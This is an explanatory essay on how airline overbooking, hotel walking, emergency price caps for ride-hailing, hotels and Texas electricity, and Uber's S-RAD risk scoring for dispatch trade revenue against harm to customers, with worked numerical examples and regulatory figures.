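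The limit still implies a price for each denied boarding, since the profit formula would stop at 104 bookings only if a denied boarding cost between about $11,000 and $32,000. If the true cost to the airline is $500, the airline gives up $688 a flight, or 3.5% of revenue, by holding to 104 bookings. That gives a revenue manager a reason to ask for a looser target.

### Making the airline pay

The US Department of Transportation doesn't limit how far airlines may overbook. It requires them to ask for volunteers before denying anyone boarding, and to compensate most passengers they bump against their will. Compensation is a penalty in the sense used earlier, because an airline may keep bumping passengers as long as it pays.

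For domestic flights in 2019, airlines owed a passenger who arrived one to two hours late 200% of the one-way fare, up to $675. For longer delays they owed 400%, up to $1,350. They owed nothing for a delay of less than an hour. Airlines may pay more than these amounts.

On the 100-seat flight, suppose the airline can put a refused passenger on a later plane for almost nothing and ignores the loss of goodwill. Without a compensation rule, its software would set no limit on bookings. If the airline owes each refused passenger 400% of a $200 fare, or $800, the software stops at 109 bookings. The payment makes the software account for the passenger's lost time, although it has no data on that time.

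However, this cost depends on the fare and has little to do with the harm to the passenger. Someone who paid $60 to fly to a wedding would be owed at most $240, while someone who paid $300 for a routine trip could be owed $1,200. GAO notes that airlines may consider the fare, check-in time and frequent-flyer status when deciding whom to refuse. An airline that refuses the passengers with the cheapest tickets pays less compensation without necessarily doing less harm.

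### Julian Simon's auction

In 1967 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, concluded that "carefully controlled overbooking" served the public. It required airlines to give each passenger they refused a voucher worth the price of the original flight, according to the NZ Herald. This fixed payment was too small for some passengers and more than others would have asked for. Airlines arbitrarily chose whom to refuse, and kept overbooking low because it caused ill will, according to the University of Illinois.

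The economist Julian Simon proposed an alternative in 1968. Each passenger on an oversold flight would write down the smallest payment they would accept to wait for the next one. The airline would pay the lowest bidder in cash, and everyone else would fly. Conversable Economist's *Julian Simon's "Almost Practical Solution to Airline Overbooking"* (2017) reprints much of the proposal, including Simon's prediction that airlines would reject it as undignified.

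Suppose five passengers would give up their seats for $100, $150, $300, $1,200 and $5,000. If the plane is one seat short and the airline picks one of them at random, the average harm is $1,350. An auction finds the passenger who minds least, so the harm is $100 and the airline pays for it. Each additional seat costs the airline more, since the second volunteer wants $150 and the third $300. Karaesmen and van Ryzin show how to include such rising costs in an overbooking model.

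In the late 1970s the Board began requiring airlines to seek volunteers but let the airlines choose the incentive. GAO found that by 2019 at least three airlines were collecting bids through a website, an app or a check-in kiosk. In one version, passengers choose from preset amounts, and the airline starts with those who picked the lowest.

Simon had expected the auction to lead to more overbooking, because it would make denied boardings cheaper for the airline. In *The Airline Oversales Auction Plan*, Simon (1994) reported that oversales had increased and more people were missing their flights, but far fewer were doing so against their will. Simon judged the result a Pareto improvement, in which some people gained and nobody lost.

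That conclusion comes from the auction's inventor, and it holds only if volunteers understand what they are giving up. Consumer advocates told GAO that airlines should have to tell every potential volunteer how much compensation they would get if they were bumped involuntarily, and that it can be paid in cash. A passenger who takes a $300 voucher without knowing that they would have received $800 in cash if bumped involuntarily may regret the deal.

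### Harms that the payment misses

The auction protects the wedding guest only if the airline keeps raising its offer until enough people accept. An airline that minimizes its costs has no reason to offer more than an involuntary refusal would cost it. Suppose that cost is $800 and the plane in the example is four seats short. The airline buys out the first three passengers, but the fourth wants $1,200. The airline saves $400 by refusing someone instead, and that person may be the wedding guest, whose loss is $5,000. Mandatory compensation can therefore limit how much airlines offer volunteers.

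In complaints that GAO reviewed from May and June 2019, one passenger reported missing a wedding and paying about $450 extra for hotels. Another missed a cruise, and some had to wait until the next day for a seat. Waits are often longer in small communities, which have fewer flights, and full planes make rebooking harder everywhere. The share of rebooked passengers who reached their destination within an hour of the original arrival time fell from 11.5% in 2012 to 0.11% in 2018.

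Goodwill gives the airline some reason to care about these losses, but only to the extent that passengers take their business elsewhere. When a passenger misses a wedding, the absence also affects the couple, who may not be the airline's customers.

Other harms fall outside the compensation rule. An airline usually owes nothing if it refuses passengers because it had to substitute a smaller plane. The share of involuntarily refused passengers who qualified for compensation fell from 76% in 2012 to 64% in 2018. Passengers moved from a premium cabin to economy get the fare difference back, but the official count of denied boardings excludes them.

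### After United Flight 3411

In April 2017, United needed four seats on a full flight from Chicago to Louisville for crew members who had to work elsewhere. Too few passengers volunteered to give up their seats for the compensation it offered, so it selected passengers to remove. One of them, David Dao, refused to leave, and airport security officers dragged him off the plane, breaking his nose. Other passengers filmed it, and their videos spread around the world.

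United then raised its maximum offer to each volunteer to $10,000 and said it would overbook less. Because it made both changes at once, its later denied-boarding figures can't show how much each contributed.

When an airline allows offers of up to $10,000, mandatory compensation no longer caps what it offers passengers to give up their seats. The airline can then pay a wedding guest who wants $5,000 to stay behind, but it will seldom need to, because someone else on the plane will usually accept less.

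The 12 largest US carriers refused boarding to 2,745 passengers against their will between July and September 2017, down from nearly 12,000 a year earlier (Clarke 2017). Refusals had already been falling before the incident, and GAO attributes part of the decline to better forecasts of no-shows, earlier requests for volunteers and more generous offers. Two of the seven airlines it reviewed said they didn't overbook, one of them only since 2017.

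United's low number of involuntary refusals suggests that it has not loosened its limits since public attention moved on, even though no regulator imposed them. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) lists 107 such refusals among 81 million passengers for United and its regional partners in the first half of 2026.

### Refusals by airline in 2026

The table gives that report's figures for January to June. American, Delta, United and Alaska include the regional airlines that fly under their brands.

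| Airline | Volunteers, 2026 | Involuntary, 2025 | Involuntary, 2026 | Involuntary per 10,000 passengers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 57,077 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Allegiant | 317 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| United | 23,600 | 111 | 107 | 0.01 |
| Southwest | 4,735 | 102 | 122 | 0.01 |
| JetBlue | 1,585 | 88 | 122 | 0.07 |
| Alaska | 8,256 | 154 | 232 | 0.09 |
| American | 42,921 | 7,163 | 5,247 | 0.52 |
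| Spirit | 6,914 | 374 | 670 | 0.91 |
| Frontier | 1,331 | 4,428 | 2,475 | 1.42 |
| All | 146,736 | 12,420 | 8,975 | 0.21 |

American and Frontier carried 27% of the passengers but accounted for 86% of those denied boarding against their will. Delta reported no such cases in the fourth quarter of 2024 or 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

Delta had no involuntary refusals, but about 6.2 of every 10,000 of its passengers gave up a seat in the first half of 2026. Volunteers and involuntary refusals together came to 4.8 per 10,000 at American and 2.2 at Frontier. Delta left behind a larger share of its passengers than either airline, though each of them accepted the compensation it offered. Nearly two-thirds of the passengers Frontier left behind had not agreed to give up their seats.

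Frontier has the best record of the three if harm includes every missed flight, but Delta does if it includes only those missed unwillingly. The second measure is closer to what passengers care about, since a volunteer has decided that the payment is worth the wait. It would be misleading if airlines pressured people into volunteering, which we can't tell from the number of volunteers.

The industry-wide rate fell from 0.33 per 10,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.15 a year later, the same rate as in the summer after the United incident. Much of the improvement came from American, where refusals fell from 4,257 to 1,953, and Frontier, where they fell from 2,966 to 1,016. One quarter is a short period, though, and in the first quarter of 2026 American had refused more people than a year earlier and Frontier about the same number.

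### Smaller planes and other causes

These figures, often read as a measure of overbooking, also include people left behind for other reasons. An airline may replace a broken plane with a smaller one, or need seats for crew, as United did in 2017. It may also have to leave passengers behind to keep a plane with 60 or fewer seats within its weight limit. When the government grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, some airlines had to use smaller planes and so refused many passengers.

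The airline tables don't divide refusals by cause. According to GAO, 36% of involuntarily refused passengers in 2018 didn't qualify for compensation, most of them because of a smaller plane, so smaller planes accounted for roughly 18% to 36% of involuntary refusals that year. The rest can't all be attributed to overbooking, because some of those passengers may have lost their seats to crew, for example.

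American's regional partners carried 27% of its passengers in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 60% of its involuntary denied boardings. Weight limits on small planes may explain part of the difference. Small planes also have fewer passengers who might volunteer to give up their seats.

Overbooking and aircraft changes can make each other worse. Suppose a 90-seat plane replaces the 100-seat one in the earlier example. If the airline had sold 100 tickets, it would leave about one person behind on average, but if it had sold 110, it would leave nine. The airline might record all nine under the exception for smaller planes and owe them nothing, although eight of them would have flown if it hadn't overbooked. Software that counts only required compensation would ignore this risk when setting the booking limit.

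### Should airlines stop overbooking?

Both consumer advocates GAO interviewed wanted an end to overbooking. They argued that the practice made sense when people could hold several reservations and skip a flight for free, but that most passengers now lose money if they don't turn up.

Non-refundable tickets change the purpose of overbooking. If every ticket in the 100-seat example is non-refundable, an airline that sells exactly 100 earns $20,000 even though ten seats are empty. If it sells 110, it expects to earn $21,604 after paying $500 for each denied boarding. Since the no-shows have already paid, the airline is being paid twice for some seats rather than making up for lost revenue, so its incentive to overbook is, if anything, stronger.

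Passengers share some of the benefit of overbooking, because filling empty seats lets more people travel and spreads the cost of each flight over more fares. Three revenue management specialists told GAO that some airlines would offer fewer discount tickets if they couldn't overbook, and two expected slightly higher average fares. One estimated the lost revenue at tens of millions of dollars. A ban wouldn't prevent airlines from refusing passengers when they switch to a smaller plane or need seats for crew.

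Delta's record suggests a less costly rule. A regulator could let airlines overbook but require them to keep raising their offers until enough passengers accept, with exceptions for safety. Airlines would then have to pay whatever the last volunteer asked, and would overbook less if that price was too high. Delta has in effect done this on the flights in these figures and still finds overbooking worthwhile.

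### Hotels

Hotels overbook for the same reasons as airlines. When too many guests arrive, the hotel can upgrade some to more expensive rooms if any are empty. If no rooms are left, it "walks" a guest, which means sending them to another hotel. *Optimal overbooking decision for hotel rooms revenue management* (2014) finds that for a hotel with one type of room, the best number of extra bookings depends on the cost of walking a guest, the cost of an unsold room and the pattern of past cancellations.

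Hotel guests arrive over many hours, so a hotel often has to decide whether to turn a guest away before it knows how many more will come. Karaesmen and van Ryzin cite research on whether to walk early arrivals (send them to another hotel) in order to keep rooms for late arrivals with guaranteed reservations, who are harder and more expensive to relocate. An airline can run an auction much more easily because most of its passengers are usually at the gate when it asks for volunteers.

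Hotels that walk a guest (turn away someone with a reservation) commonly pay for transport and a night elsewhere, but they do so under custom, company policy or contract. No US federal rule sets compensation for walked guests or requires hotels to ask for volunteers first. Hotels also do not have to report how many guests they walk, so there is no public record to compare with the airlines'.

Weaker rules make it cheaper to turn people away. Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms at $200, each guest has a 90% chance of arriving, and no-shows get a refund. Walking a guest costs the hotel $200 for a room nearby and $50 for a taxi. The formula then allows 114 bookings. On nights when bookings reach that limit, the hotel walks three guests on average, and at least one on three nights out of four. If it also had to pay each walked guest $250 in compensation, it would stop at 110 bookings and walk an average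 of 0.8 guests on nights that reached the new limit.

If the hotel could instead find a room nearby for $130 and pay $50 for the taxi, walking a guest would cost $180, less than the $200 the guest pays. The formula would then set no limit on bookings, because the hotel would make $20 on every guest it walked. Its only reason to stop would be the risk of losing future customers, and that risk is small for travellers who are unlikely to visit the city again.

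## Price caps in emergencies

Someone leaving a flooded neighbourhood may have one way out and no time to compare prices, unlike an ordinary traveller, who can usually find another room if a hotel turns them away. Software that maximizes revenue can therefore charge far more than usual in an emergency. Many US states limit emergency price increases, but most of these laws predate software that raises prices without anyone deciding to.

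Uber's fares rose steeply in New York during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and customers accused it of price gouging. New York's law, passed in the late 1970s as heating oil prices rose, forbids "unconscionably excessive prices" during an abnormal disruption of the market but sets no numerical threshold. In April 2014 the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote in the New York Times that Uber might have broken the law. According to Vaughan's *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, the company accepted a numerical limit in a three-year agreement that July and promised a similar policy nationwide.

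### The 60-day formula

Uber expresses a surge as a multiple of the normal fare. City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* explains that the agreement limited Uber's emergency prices to the range of the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days. VentureBeat adds that those three had to be days without an emergency.

Suppose the highest multipliers on the five busiest days of the past 60 were 4.9, 4.2, 3.5, 2.8 and 2.6. Uber drops the first three, which makes the cap 2.8, so a trip that normally costs $20 can cost up to $56. The three dropped multipliers must come from different days. If riders on the busiest night had also paid 4.8 and 4.7 times the normal fare, and Uber instead dropped the three highest multipliers regardless of the day, the cap would be 4.2.

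The formula is a hard constraint that can be set without estimating demand or deciding what fare is fair. It is also mild, since the cap would have changed fares on at most three of the previous 60 days. Its main weakness is that it depends on Uber's own prices. A run of holidays and concerts before a storm raises the cap, and riders can't calculate it because they don't have Uber's price records.

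### What starts the cap

The cap applied only during an abnormal disruption of the market. Washington Examiner's *Uber settles with New York AG, will comply with price gouging law* (2014) lists the causes that New York law recognizes, including severe weather, power failures, strikes, civil disorder and other disruptions that lead to a declared state of emergency. The rule works well for a forecast blizzard because officials can declare an emergency before the snow arrives, but an attack comes without warning. Surge pricing can change every couple of minutes in response to the number of people requesting rides, whatever their reason.

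In December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café, and people rushed to leave the business district. Uber fares in the area reportedly rose to four times the earlier price. Uber at first defended the increase as a way to bring in drivers, according to CNNMoney (2014). It later made rides out of the area free and refunded the higher fares. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) published the company's explanation that surge pricing had started automatically and that failing to stop it immediately was "the wrong decision".

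The same delay occurred in London in June 2017. *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) reports that Uber suspended surge pricing around London Bridge at about 10:50 p.m., nearly an hour after a terrorist attack began, and refunded fares in the area. Fares also spiked after a shooting on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, before Uber turned off surge pricing and capped fares across the city, according to Fortune (2022). Refunds don't help people who saw the high fare and decided to walk.

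New South Wales has tried to shorten the delay. When Sydney's trains stopped in March 2023, Uber said the transport authority had not warned it, according to Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage*. It then lowered the surge and promised refunds. NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* describes a later agreement to set up a direct line between Uber's security centre and the state's transport control room. Uber limits surge pricing until other transport is available and demand falls, but keeps some of it to attract drivers. A person still has to notice the disruption and act. Software could instead hold any sudden, unexplained surge at a modest level until someone had checked the cause, but this would mean fewer drivers on nights when the cause was an ordinary event such as a concert.

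### From "will be capped" to "can intervene"

The first big test of the agreement in New York was a blizzard in January 2015. Uber capped fares at 2.8 times normal in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, and said it would donate its proceeds to the Red Cross. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2015) that "dynamic pricing will be capped" during states of emergency. Donating the proceeds removed Uber's direct financial gain from the surge, while drivers could still earn more for going out in the snow.

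The cap didn't satisfy everyone. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, said it would be immoral to charge people extra because of a natural disaster, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*. In *Uber caps surge pricing during blizzard, but people still complain*, Primack (2015) worried that 2.8 times the normal fare might not be enough to get drivers onto the roads. A year later, Uber capped UberX fares in another New York snowstorm from 8 a.m. on Saturday until the mayor declared the snow emergency over, according to Digital Trends' *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing*.

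Uber's national policy was looser from the start. METRO Magazine (2014) reported that riders in the San Francisco area said fares reached 3.8 times normal during a severe storm in December 2014, and that a taxi trade group accused Uber of breaking its promise to cap prices in "disasters and relevant states of emergency". That wording left room to argue about whether the storm qualified.

The New York agreement's three-year term ended in July 2017. In its 2026 transparency report, Uber says only that it "can intervene to cap surge pricing" in exceptional situations, such as major emergencies that might affect public safety. That wording includes no formula and doesn't oblige the company to act. Uber may have stricter internal rules, but riders can't hold the company to them.

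New York's price-gouging law still applies, so enforcement now depends more on complaints. During floods in September 2023, a reporter's usual $45 Uber trip cost $132.90, or 2.95 times as much (Buckley and Carrion, 2023, *New York AG warns New Yorkers of price gouging during stormy weather*). The 2015 cap, which Uber had agreed with one attorney general, would have allowed $126, close to the fares that prompted a later one to warn of gouging. In May 2026, during a strike on the Long Island Rail Road, a ride-hailing company quoted one traveller $297 to get home from the airport. The attorney general's office asked the public to report such cases, according to Newsday.

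### Do caps cause shortages?

The usual objection to a price cap is that it keeps drivers at home just when people need them. Suppose that during a storm, 1,000 people want a ride at the normal fare and 300 drivers are willing to work, each making one trip. Every increase of 1 in the fare multiplier deters 150 riders and brings out 100 more drivers.

| Rule | Multiplier | People requesting | Trips | Left without a ride |
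|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.8 | 580 | 580 | 0 |
| Cap of 2.8 | 2.8 | 730 | 480 | 250 |
| No surge allowed | 1.0 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

In this example, the 2.8 cap reduces the number of trips by 100, and a complete ban reduces it by 280. The uncapped fare leaves nobody waiting, partly because it deters 420 people. If road closures allowed only 300 drivers to work at any fare, all three rules would produce 300 trips. The higher fare would then affect only who travels and how much they pay.

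Surge pricing can also create a shortage. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) uses game theory and price records to show that drivers may gain by going offline together until the fare rises. A cap limits that gain.

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on who benefits. An earlier draft (Castillo, 2020) describes the data, which cover about half a million UberX trips in central Houston between March 16 and April 8, 2017, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor there. The records show where riders and drivers were every few seconds, including riders who looked at a fare and closed the app.

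Fares tend to be high when Uber is busy, so comparing periods with high and low fares wouldn't show how people respond to price. Castillo instead used the fact that Uber rounded its surge multipliers. If the software calculated 1.24 in one place and 1.26 in another, conditions were almost identical, but riders might see 1.2 in the first and 1.3 in the second. Differences in behaviour across such a boundary show the effect of price. Castillo also used chance differences in how near drivers were to measure how riders respond to waiting, and took longer-run responses from experiments. Castillo then built a model from these estimates and simulated the market with and without surge pricing. In the simulation without it, Uber could still choose the overall level of its fares.

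The draft's figures imply revenue of about $12 a trip, which gives the approximate amounts in the last column.

| Group | Effect of surge pricing, share of gross revenue | On a $12 trip |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | +3.57% | +43 cents |
| Drivers | −0.98% | −12 cents |
| Uber's current profit | −0.50% | −6 cents |
| Total welfare | +2.15% | +26 cents |

Riders at all income levels gain from surge pricing. Drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. The draft attributes the riders' gains to shorter waits, lower average fares, and trips going to people willing to pay more for them. With a single fare, Uber would have to keep it high all day to avoid a spiral in which drivers waste time on distant pickups. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2018, *Surge pricing solves the wild goose chase*) likewise argue that banning surge pricing would probably keep fares high all the time.

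The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The draft estimated the riders' gain at 5.25% of revenue and Uber's loss at 1.77%, and both estimates were considerably smaller in the published version.

The study also provides little evidence about a cap that lasts three days. It compares surge pricing with a single year-round fare level, and part of the riders' gain from surge pricing comes from lower fares on quiet days, which an emergency cap would not change. Its data end more than four months before Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston. Giving rides to those who will pay most is harder to defend in a flood, when a rich person who wants to get home may outbid a poor person who needs to evacuate.

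### Las Vegas without surge pricing

Nevada's rule was much stricter than New York's. Since September 2015, the Nevada Administrative Code's *Notification of base rates; prohibition against excessive fares during emergency* (2015) has barred ride-hailing companies from charging more during an emergency than the base rate on file when it began. The governor's office later said the rule was intended for short emergencies, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Regulation change should ease Uber, Lyft wait times*. The state's Covid-19 emergency, declared in March 2020, lasted more than a year.

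Uber's main example of what happens without surge pricing is Las Vegas, where Uber says a ban left thousands of riders stranded at the airport until the governor made an exemption. The state regulator's figures confirm a shortage. Peak waits had risen by 225% since March 2021, and some riders waited as long as 30 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Sisolak lifts ban on ride-share surge pricing*. But the ban had already been in force for a year by March 2021, so it can't explain that rise by itself. Visitors were returning, and the ban kept fares from rising in response.

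The number of drivers had also fallen sharply for other reasons. David Newton, a commissioner at the Nevada Transportation Authority, told KNPR (2021) that about 39,000 people drove for the apps before the pandemic and 13,000 to 14,000 after it began. Newton mentioned fear of infection, a lack of riders and unemployment benefits, while the companies blamed the lack of surge pay. Taxi firms couldn't find enough drivers either, though the comparison is imperfect because regulated taxi fares couldn't surge.

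Fares in Philadelphia reached record highs in July 2021, yet riders found fewer cars and waited longer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). High fares evidently didn't end the shortage within a few months. Uber's lobbyist told Nevada legislators that Las Vegas had the worst reliability in the country. If that is correct, the ban on surge pricing may well have made a national shortage worse there. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need to compare how waits changed after it ended with how they changed in a similar tourist city where surge pricing had continued.

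The regulator considered loosening the rule to allow surge pricing seven days after an emergency declaration. A bill in the Nevada Legislature would also have allowed it after a week, but would have required companies to pass all the extra revenue to the driver. That condition would keep the incentive for drivers while removing the company's direct gain from a higher fare.

Uber drafted an amendment with a different limit, the average of the three highest multipliers in the past 60 days, according to The Nevada Independent's *Surge pricing in emergencies, monitored self-driving cars among bills affecting ride-hailing companies*. In the earlier list, those are 4.9, 4.2 and 3.5, which average 4.2. The New York formula excludes those three days and gives 2.8. Both formulas use the company's own prices over 60 days, but a trip that normally costs $20 could have cost up to $84 under Uber's, compared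 with $56 under New York's.

The governor ended the ban by emergency order in 2021, and the Associated Press reported that future bans would last only 30 days, but the rule in force in September 2024 has no such limit. The state applied the full ban again in August 2026, during wildfires near Reno. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Rideshare Surge Pricing Prohibited During Governor’s Declared State of Emergency* (2026) says that companies may not charge surge prices in the affected area until the emergency ends. The authority asks passengers to keep screenshots of suspicious fares. Companies must file their base rates, so the regulator can check a screenshot against the filed rate. Riders could not make such a check under New York's formula.

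### Hotels and homes after the Los Angeles fires

Even without a legal cap, hotels seldom raise prices as far as they could. The economist Richard Thaler told Chow (2014) that they rarely charge more than three times the normal price because they want guests to come back. That informal limit is close to Uber's limit of 2.8 times the normal price.

California's limit is far lower. Once officials declare an emergency, hotels generally may not raise their advertised rates by more than 10%, except to cover certain cost increases or reflect regular seasonal changes. The rule took effect in Los Angeles when the governor declared an emergency over the fires on January 7, 2025. A hotel that had been charging $200 could charge up to $220. Uber's formula would have allowed $450 if the hotel had charged that much on its fourth-busiest day in the past two months.

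The 10% limit can be hard to apply to hotels that use revenue management software, which may offer the same room at $180 for Tuesday and $260 for Saturday and change both prices several times a day. An inspector has to decide which price on January 7 is the starting point for a stay two weeks later. The hotel could make this easier by saving its whole calendar of prices when the emergency begins and preventing the software from exceeding 110% of the saved price for any date.

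A price cap reduces supply less for hotels than for ride-hailing, because a hotel can't build rooms in a week. It mainly changes who gets the rooms. If 160 families are looking for the last 100 rooms, at least 60 families have to go elsewhere at any price. A cap of $220 gives the rooms to the families who book first rather than those who can pay $600. Higher prices can free up some rooms, though, because a family that would take two at $220 may make do with one at $600.

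Short-term rentals are different because owners can let homes that weren't on the market, and a strict cap might discourage some of them from doing so. Enforcement is easier in principle, because the booking platform has a record of every price and can reject any increase above 10%. In July 2025 the Los Angeles city attorney sued Airbnb, alleging that it had allowed illegal increases on at least 2,000 properties after the fires began. The city attorney acknowledged in the complaint that Airbnb later took steps to stop them. The state attorney general also sent hundreds of warning letters to hotels and landlords.

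### Fares before a hurricane

Since states generally can't regulate air fares, any cap before a hurricane is usually the airline's own choice.

Airlines' ordinary revenue management software makes evacuation expensive even if nobody changes a fare. Families fleeing a storm book late, as business travellers do, when only the expensive fares are still open. To cap what they pay, the airline has to override the software and reopen a low fare on flights that would sell out anyway.

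As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017, JetBlue and American capped many nonstop fares out of the state at $99, and Delta set a limit of $399. A full plane with 160 seats brings in at most $15,840 under a $99 cap, compared with $63,840 at $399. The airline may also have to fly the plane in nearly empty. A low cap therefore gives airlines little financial reason to add flights, although goodwill may be reason enough for a few days. Large airlines again announced caps and added seats before Hurricane Milton in October 2024.

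No regulator set these fare caps. An airline can choose the routes, dates and amount, and could withdraw the caps without breaking a rule. They cost the airline little revenue because the storm soon closes the airport.

### Texas at $9,000 a megawatt-hour

The limits described so far keep prices down for customers in trouble. Texas regulators deliberately set the cap in their electricity market high. Power plants there are paid mostly for the energy they sell, with no separate payment for being ready, so a plant that runs only a few hours a year must earn enough in those hours to stay in business. A plant that needs $100,000 a year per megawatt, ignoring fuel, earns it in about 11 hours at the old cap of $9,000 per MWh.

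In February 2021, extreme cold froze power plants and gas equipment while demand for heating soared. The grid operator, ERCOT, cut power to keep the system from collapsing, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity. State health officials later counted 246 deaths linked to the storm.

At one point during the blackouts, the wholesale price fell to about $1,200 because the pricing software didn't count demand from the households that ERCOT had cut off, so the shortage looked smaller than it was. The state's utility commission ordered ERCOT to correct this and keep the price at the $9,000 cap while the outages continued. But a high price can't quickly thaw a frozen plant, and ERCOT kept the price at the cap for about 32 hours after it stopped ordering blackouts. The market's independent monitor first estimated that this added $16 billion in charges, and later gave much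 lower net figures. The commission refused to recalculate the prices, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld its orders in 2024.

Most households had fixed rates, so these prices didn't immediately affect their bills. But about 29,000 households were customers of Griddy, a retailer that charged $9.99 a month and passed on the wholesale price. That had often been a good deal, but at the cap a kilowatt-hour cost $9 instead of perhaps 12 cents. A house averaging two kilowatts for 80 hours would owe $1,440 for energy that would cost $19 at 12 cents. Griddy had urged its customers to switch retailers before prices peaked, but some couldn't do so in time and received bills for thousands of dollars.

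The high price was supposed to make customers use less electricity, but turning off the heating to save money during a freeze is dangerous. ERCOT expelled Griddy from the market, and the company went bankrupt and released customers from about $29 million in unpaid bills. Texas then banned plans of this kind for households. Everyone else still has to pay for the storm, because the state let utilities and power companies borrow billions of dollars that customers will repay over many years.

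Texas lowered its wholesale price cap to $5,000 in January 2022. A 2021 law also required a lower emergency cap once the price had stayed at the maximum for 12 hours within a day, and the commission set it at $2,000. If prices stayed at the limit for the same 80 hours, the house on a Griddy plan would owe $392 instead of $1,440.

The lower cap also weakens the reward for keeping a plant ready, since the plant that needed 11 hours at $9,000 needs 20 at $5,000. The state no longer relies on that reward alone, as the same law requires power plants to prepare for cold weather or face fines.

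## Assault risk in ride-hailing dispatch

Uber's choice of driver for a trip can affect the risk of sexual assault. Uber tries to reduce this risk with Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch (S-RAD), which scores each possible pairing of a driver and a rider. The matching software considers the score along with distance and waiting time. Uber built S-RAD itself and decides how strict it is.

Much of what the public knows about the tool comes from lawsuits by passengers. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on sealed court records, internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees.

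### From 43 predictors to a national system

In 2016 Uber's data scientists reported that safety incidents were rare but predictable. A 2017 internal presentation described a machine-learning model that used 43 predictors to forecast which pairings of drivers and riders might lead to an incident. The predictors included earlier safety incidents, feedback about a "creepy driver" and the number of bars near the pickup point.

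Uber tested S-RAD in Los Angeles in 2018 and found that it "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on its basic ride option. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many trips the tool flagged. If it flagged 15% of trips, it did no better than chance, but if it flagged only 1%, it caught 15 times as many assaults as random flagging would have. Uber's staff evidently thought it worked, because a presentation a few months later described it as potentially the company's most effective way to prevent sexual assaults. By 2022 Uber was using it across the United States.

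### Ranking pairings and blocking them

S-RAD scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk. Uber can use a score to move a pairing down the list of possible matches, which works like a penalty in the objective, or to block the match, which works like a hard constraint.

Suppose a rider requests a trip when three drivers are nearby. Driver A is 3 minutes away with a risk score of 0.85, driver B is 6 minutes away with 0.60, and driver C is 14 minutes away with 0.30. If the software counts each 0.1 of risk as one extra minute of waiting, the totals are 11.5 minutes for A, 12 for B and 17 for C, so it offers the trip to A. If each 0.1 counts as two minutes, the totals are 20, 18 and 20, and the trip goes to B. A rule that blocks every pairing above 0.8 excludes A, so the trip again goes to B.

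Ranking and blocking differ most when A is the only driver nearby. Ranking sends A whatever the score, while blocking leaves the rider without a car. A system that only ranks will therefore dispatch some pairings it has scored as very risky. Uber doesn't disclose how many minutes of extra waiting it accepts for a lower score.

Uber does both. The thresholds at which it could block a trip vary with the city and the time of day, according to Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*. A pairing with a score of 0.85 might therefore go ahead in one city but not in another. If Uber set its thresholds to block the same share of trips everywhere, it would permit the highest risk in the most dangerous cities. A single national threshold would avoid that, but it would reduce service most in those cities.

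A 2021 brainstorming document about Uber's safety standards said the company's goal was to protect itself and "set the tolerable risk level for our operations". Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, told Steel that no level of sexual assault is tolerable. But any threshold for blocking trips permits some risk unless it blocks every trip.

### What the score leaves out

Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score doesn't use the driver's gender or past complaints against them. This is surprising because, according to the internal documents Steel describes, the offenders are overwhelmingly men, with low ratings and records of sexual misconduct complaints. The 2017 model had also used incident history.

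Uber handles complaints separately and says it bans drivers who receive multiple safety reports, but that process can miss drivers. In December 2023, a woman in Houston reported that her driver had raped her. Her trip should have taken 22 minutes but lasted about five hours. Uber's investigation found that the driver had already been accused of sexual misconduct twice, for inappropriate comments.

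The score includes the place and the hour, and it treats drivers who request many weekend and night trips as riskier because they may be looking for vulnerable passengers. In *Uber's record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025), Uber says that for a new rider's late-night trip from a nightlife area, the software may favour experienced drivers with a strong record of late-night trips and good feedback. This seems to conflict with the score's treatment of night drivers, but both could be true if the model distinguishes a long, well-reviewed record from an unusual concentration on weekend nights.

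The place and hour of a request are the same for every driver who could take it, so they raise all the risk scores together. Ranking can reduce risk only as far as the drivers differ. Outside a bar at 2 a.m., every available pairing may have a high risk score, and the software will still choose one unless Uber blocks the match.

### Uber's 10% figure

According to a 2024 internal document cited by Steel, S-RAD "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Nilles replied that a high-risk label doesn't mean someone faces an imminent threat. Uber says S-RAD can reduce incidents overall but can't reliably predict whether a particular trip will end in one.

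Uber credits S-RAD with cutting the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports by 10% since its launch. Uber received an average of about 67,000 such reports a year between 2017 and 2022, so if that is right, the reduction would mean several thousand fewer each year.

Uber describes this 10% reduction as part of a 44% drop from 2017 to 2022, but the 44% refers to serious sexual assaults, while the 10% also covers misconduct such as flirting and staring. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show how much of the decline had other causes. According to *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable* (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026), the number of serious reports fell from 5,981 in 2017 and 2018 to 2,717 in 2021 and 2022. This 55% fall is larger than the 44% fall in the rate, which suggests that Uber also provided fewer trips in the later years.

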